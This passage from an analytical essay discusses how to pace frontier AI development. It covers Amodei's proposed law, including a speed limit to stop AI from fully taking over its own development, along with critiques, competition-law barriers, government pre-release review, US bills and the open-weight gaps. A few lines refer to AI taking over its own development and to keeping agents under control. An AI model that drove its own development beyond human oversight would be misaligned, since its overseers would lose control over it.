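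Bostrom's table of delays supports this reasoning, since it shows that waiting achieves little when safety work barely reduces the risk. But extra time has uses besides studying models. Amodei himself wants time for public deliberation, which could have started in 2023. A slower start would also have given regulators more time to hire and train staff, and companies more time to build strong defences against theft, both of which take years.

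In his November essay, Amodei proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to stop AI from fully taking over its own development, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. He still opposes stopping or pausing development, which he considers infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. But he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely.

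A limit on the speed of AI progress would require a way to measure it, and Anthropic's policy has a definition that could serve as a starting point. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power as the year before, and better methods make each unit of computing three times as effective. The combined gain is ninefold. At double the normal rate, developers would make two years' progress in one, an 81-fold gain. The inputs to this calculation are hard to observe, and METR's doubts about the early warning threshold show that a company and its evaluators can disagree even when both have seen the records. A limit on the size of training runs would be easier to check, but it wouldn't cover progress that comes from better methods.

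### Who should set the pace?

Karpf believes Amodei's concern is genuine but doesn't want him, or any other chief executive, to set the pace. Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei published the plan, and in Karpf's view every proposal in it benefits Anthropic and will last only as long as it suits the company. He would rather see regulators enforce existing law more aggressively and hold companies liable for the harm their products cause.

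The point about the leader holds whatever Amodei's motives are, because the company in front stays in front if every company slows down by the same amount. But Karpf also claims that Amodei supports only rules that give Anthropic an advantage, and the November essay is evidence against that. Mowshowitz's review, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), shows that Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter safety laws in most areas, and doesn't want compliance with a federal law to protect companies from being sued. Neither position obviously benefits Anthropic commercially.

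Mowshowitz has a different objection, which is that pulling rivals toward better safety isn't a great trade-off if it also pulls them toward superintelligence sooner. Amodei wants Anthropic to lead a "race to the top" in which rivals copy its good practices. For example, he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice attracted them to Anthropic, and says those companies then take more interest in it. But he admits that being ahead also speeds up the field, and that a company can influence rivals this way without leading, though less strongly.

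Companies that agree to slow down may also break competition law. Agreements between competitors to limit output are suspect because cartels use them to raise prices, and a joint decision to delay new models could look very similar. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, also examines the danger that companies might divide up markets or share commercially sensitive information. He argues that the possibility of an investigation can deter companies from cooperating on safety, even if they would win in court. Anthropic asked US regulators in 2024 to explain which kinds of safety coordination the law allows.

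Some forms of cooperation are riskier under competition law than others. Companies already share some safety information through the Frontier Model Forum. Felstead lists further options, including testing each other's models, reporting incidents to each other and pausing together if a model crosses an agreed threshold. He proposes new legislation or official guidance to protect such cooperation while keeping the main principles of competition law.

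Those principles are worth keeping. In the version of the two-company game where disasters are 100 times less likely, an agreement to wait would leave society about 5.8 units worse off and the companies very slightly better off. In the original version, the same agreement leaves society 12 units better off. Nobody can tell from the companies' willingness to sign which version they are in, so someone other than the companies should judge whether the danger justifies the delay. If a government sets the limit, the companies are obeying a rule rather than making a private bargain, which removes much of the legal difficulty. Amodei accepts that some kinds of coordination will need government support.

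### Government review before release

Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported on 10 June that Amodei had called for government power over dangerous models. Two days later, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on 1 July.

According to Lawfare's analysis of the administration's approach, which also covers the limits on GPT-5.6, an executive order that June called for a "voluntary framework" giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but Lawfare concludes that the result is a licensing system in practice. In early November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information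 on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

Government review before release could reduce both bias and the incentive to rush, but secret criteria weaken both benefits. A company can't prepare for a standard it hasn't seen, or tell whether the government holds its rivals to the same one. If companies only have to give the government access and wait thirty days, they will still race, because each will hurry to submit its model first. Review changes that incentive when the government refuses models that fail a safety standard. If a regulator in the two-company game could reliably reject any release with more than a 0.1% chance of disaster, both companies would have to finish their safety work before releasing.

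By 4 December members of Congress had put forward three major proposals for such a regulator, none of which had become law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) explains that each would place the regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. They differ mainly in what else they would do:

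- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

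The SAFE AI Act comes closest to meeting Karpf's objections, because a company couldn't turn away the government's evaluators. Its liability rule would also cover the outsiders who now bear most of the risk. Amodei wants companies to be liable only when they fail to take reasonable care. The draft's weakness is that most of its measures would take 18 months to start. A company releasing a model every six weeks would release 13 in that time.

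The choice between a power to block and a requirement for approval matters most when the evidence is unclear.

| Arrangement | What has to happen before a release | If the evidence is unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | Anthropic concludes that the benefits justify the risks | Anthropic decides |
| OpenAI's framework | OpenAI concludes that its safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm | OpenAI decides |
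| Voluntary framework | The government can examine the model | The release goes ahead unless the government intervenes |
| Power to block | Nothing, unless the regulator finds the model dangerous | The release probably goes ahead |
| Required approval | The company satisfies the regulator | The release waits |

Suppose companies want to release ten models. Tests show that three are safe and one is dangerous, but are inconclusive for the other six. A regulator that has to prove danger can stop only one release, while one that requires proof of safety stops seven. Requiring proof of safety delays a lot of useful work if most of the six uncertain models are harmless. But if even one of them could start an epidemic, requiring proof of danger may allow a disaster.

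Häggström would put the burden of proof on the developer. The case for this is especially strong for open weights, because a regulator that discovers the danger a week after publication can no longer block access to them. If access is restricted, the regulator can still intervene after release, so requiring full proof in advance is harder to justify. Either rule also needs a regulator expert enough to understand the tests and independent enough to refuse a company that the White House wants to win.

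### Companies and countries outside the agreement

A US law wouldn't bind a developer in China, and Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors no longer applies if even one competitor is careless. This matters less if the developers beyond the law's reach are far behind.

On 3 December 2026, the best model with downloadable weights, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The best American model with downloadable weights, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. Sebastian Raschka calculated both gaps from benchmark scores in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). For hacking, Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) put the gap at six to seven months in October.

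These gaps are short compared with the extra year or two that Amodei hopes to gain. If the leading companies halved their speed and a developer three months behind did not slow down, it would catch up in six months. A developer six to seven months behind would take 12 to 14 months. A slowdown by American companies could therefore gain useful time, but probably not as much as Amodei wants unless the outsiders slow down as well.

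Trailing companies might slow down somewhat without an agreement. Some developers train their models on the answers of stronger ones, as Anthropic acknowledges in its own case, so they have less to copy when the frontier slows. The measured gaps also leave out the leading companies' unreleased models. If those companies delay releases but continue development, the public gap will shrink even though their real lead may not.

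Amodei wants the United States to seek an agreement with China on AI safety while keeping its export controls, and he welcomes a new hotline between the two governments for reporting AI incidents. A hotline can reduce confusion after an accident, but it can't show whether either country is keeping to a limit on the pace of AI development. Checking compliance would require inspections or monitoring of large computing centres, and governments may be even less willing than companies to let a rival's inspectors in.

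Releases by other developers weaken some reasons for restraint more than others. Restricting access to a model that is good at hacking protects few people once anyone can download an equally good one, but until then it gives defenders time to fix their systems. A company that keeps its own agents under control still prevents accidents those agents could cause, whatever other developers do.
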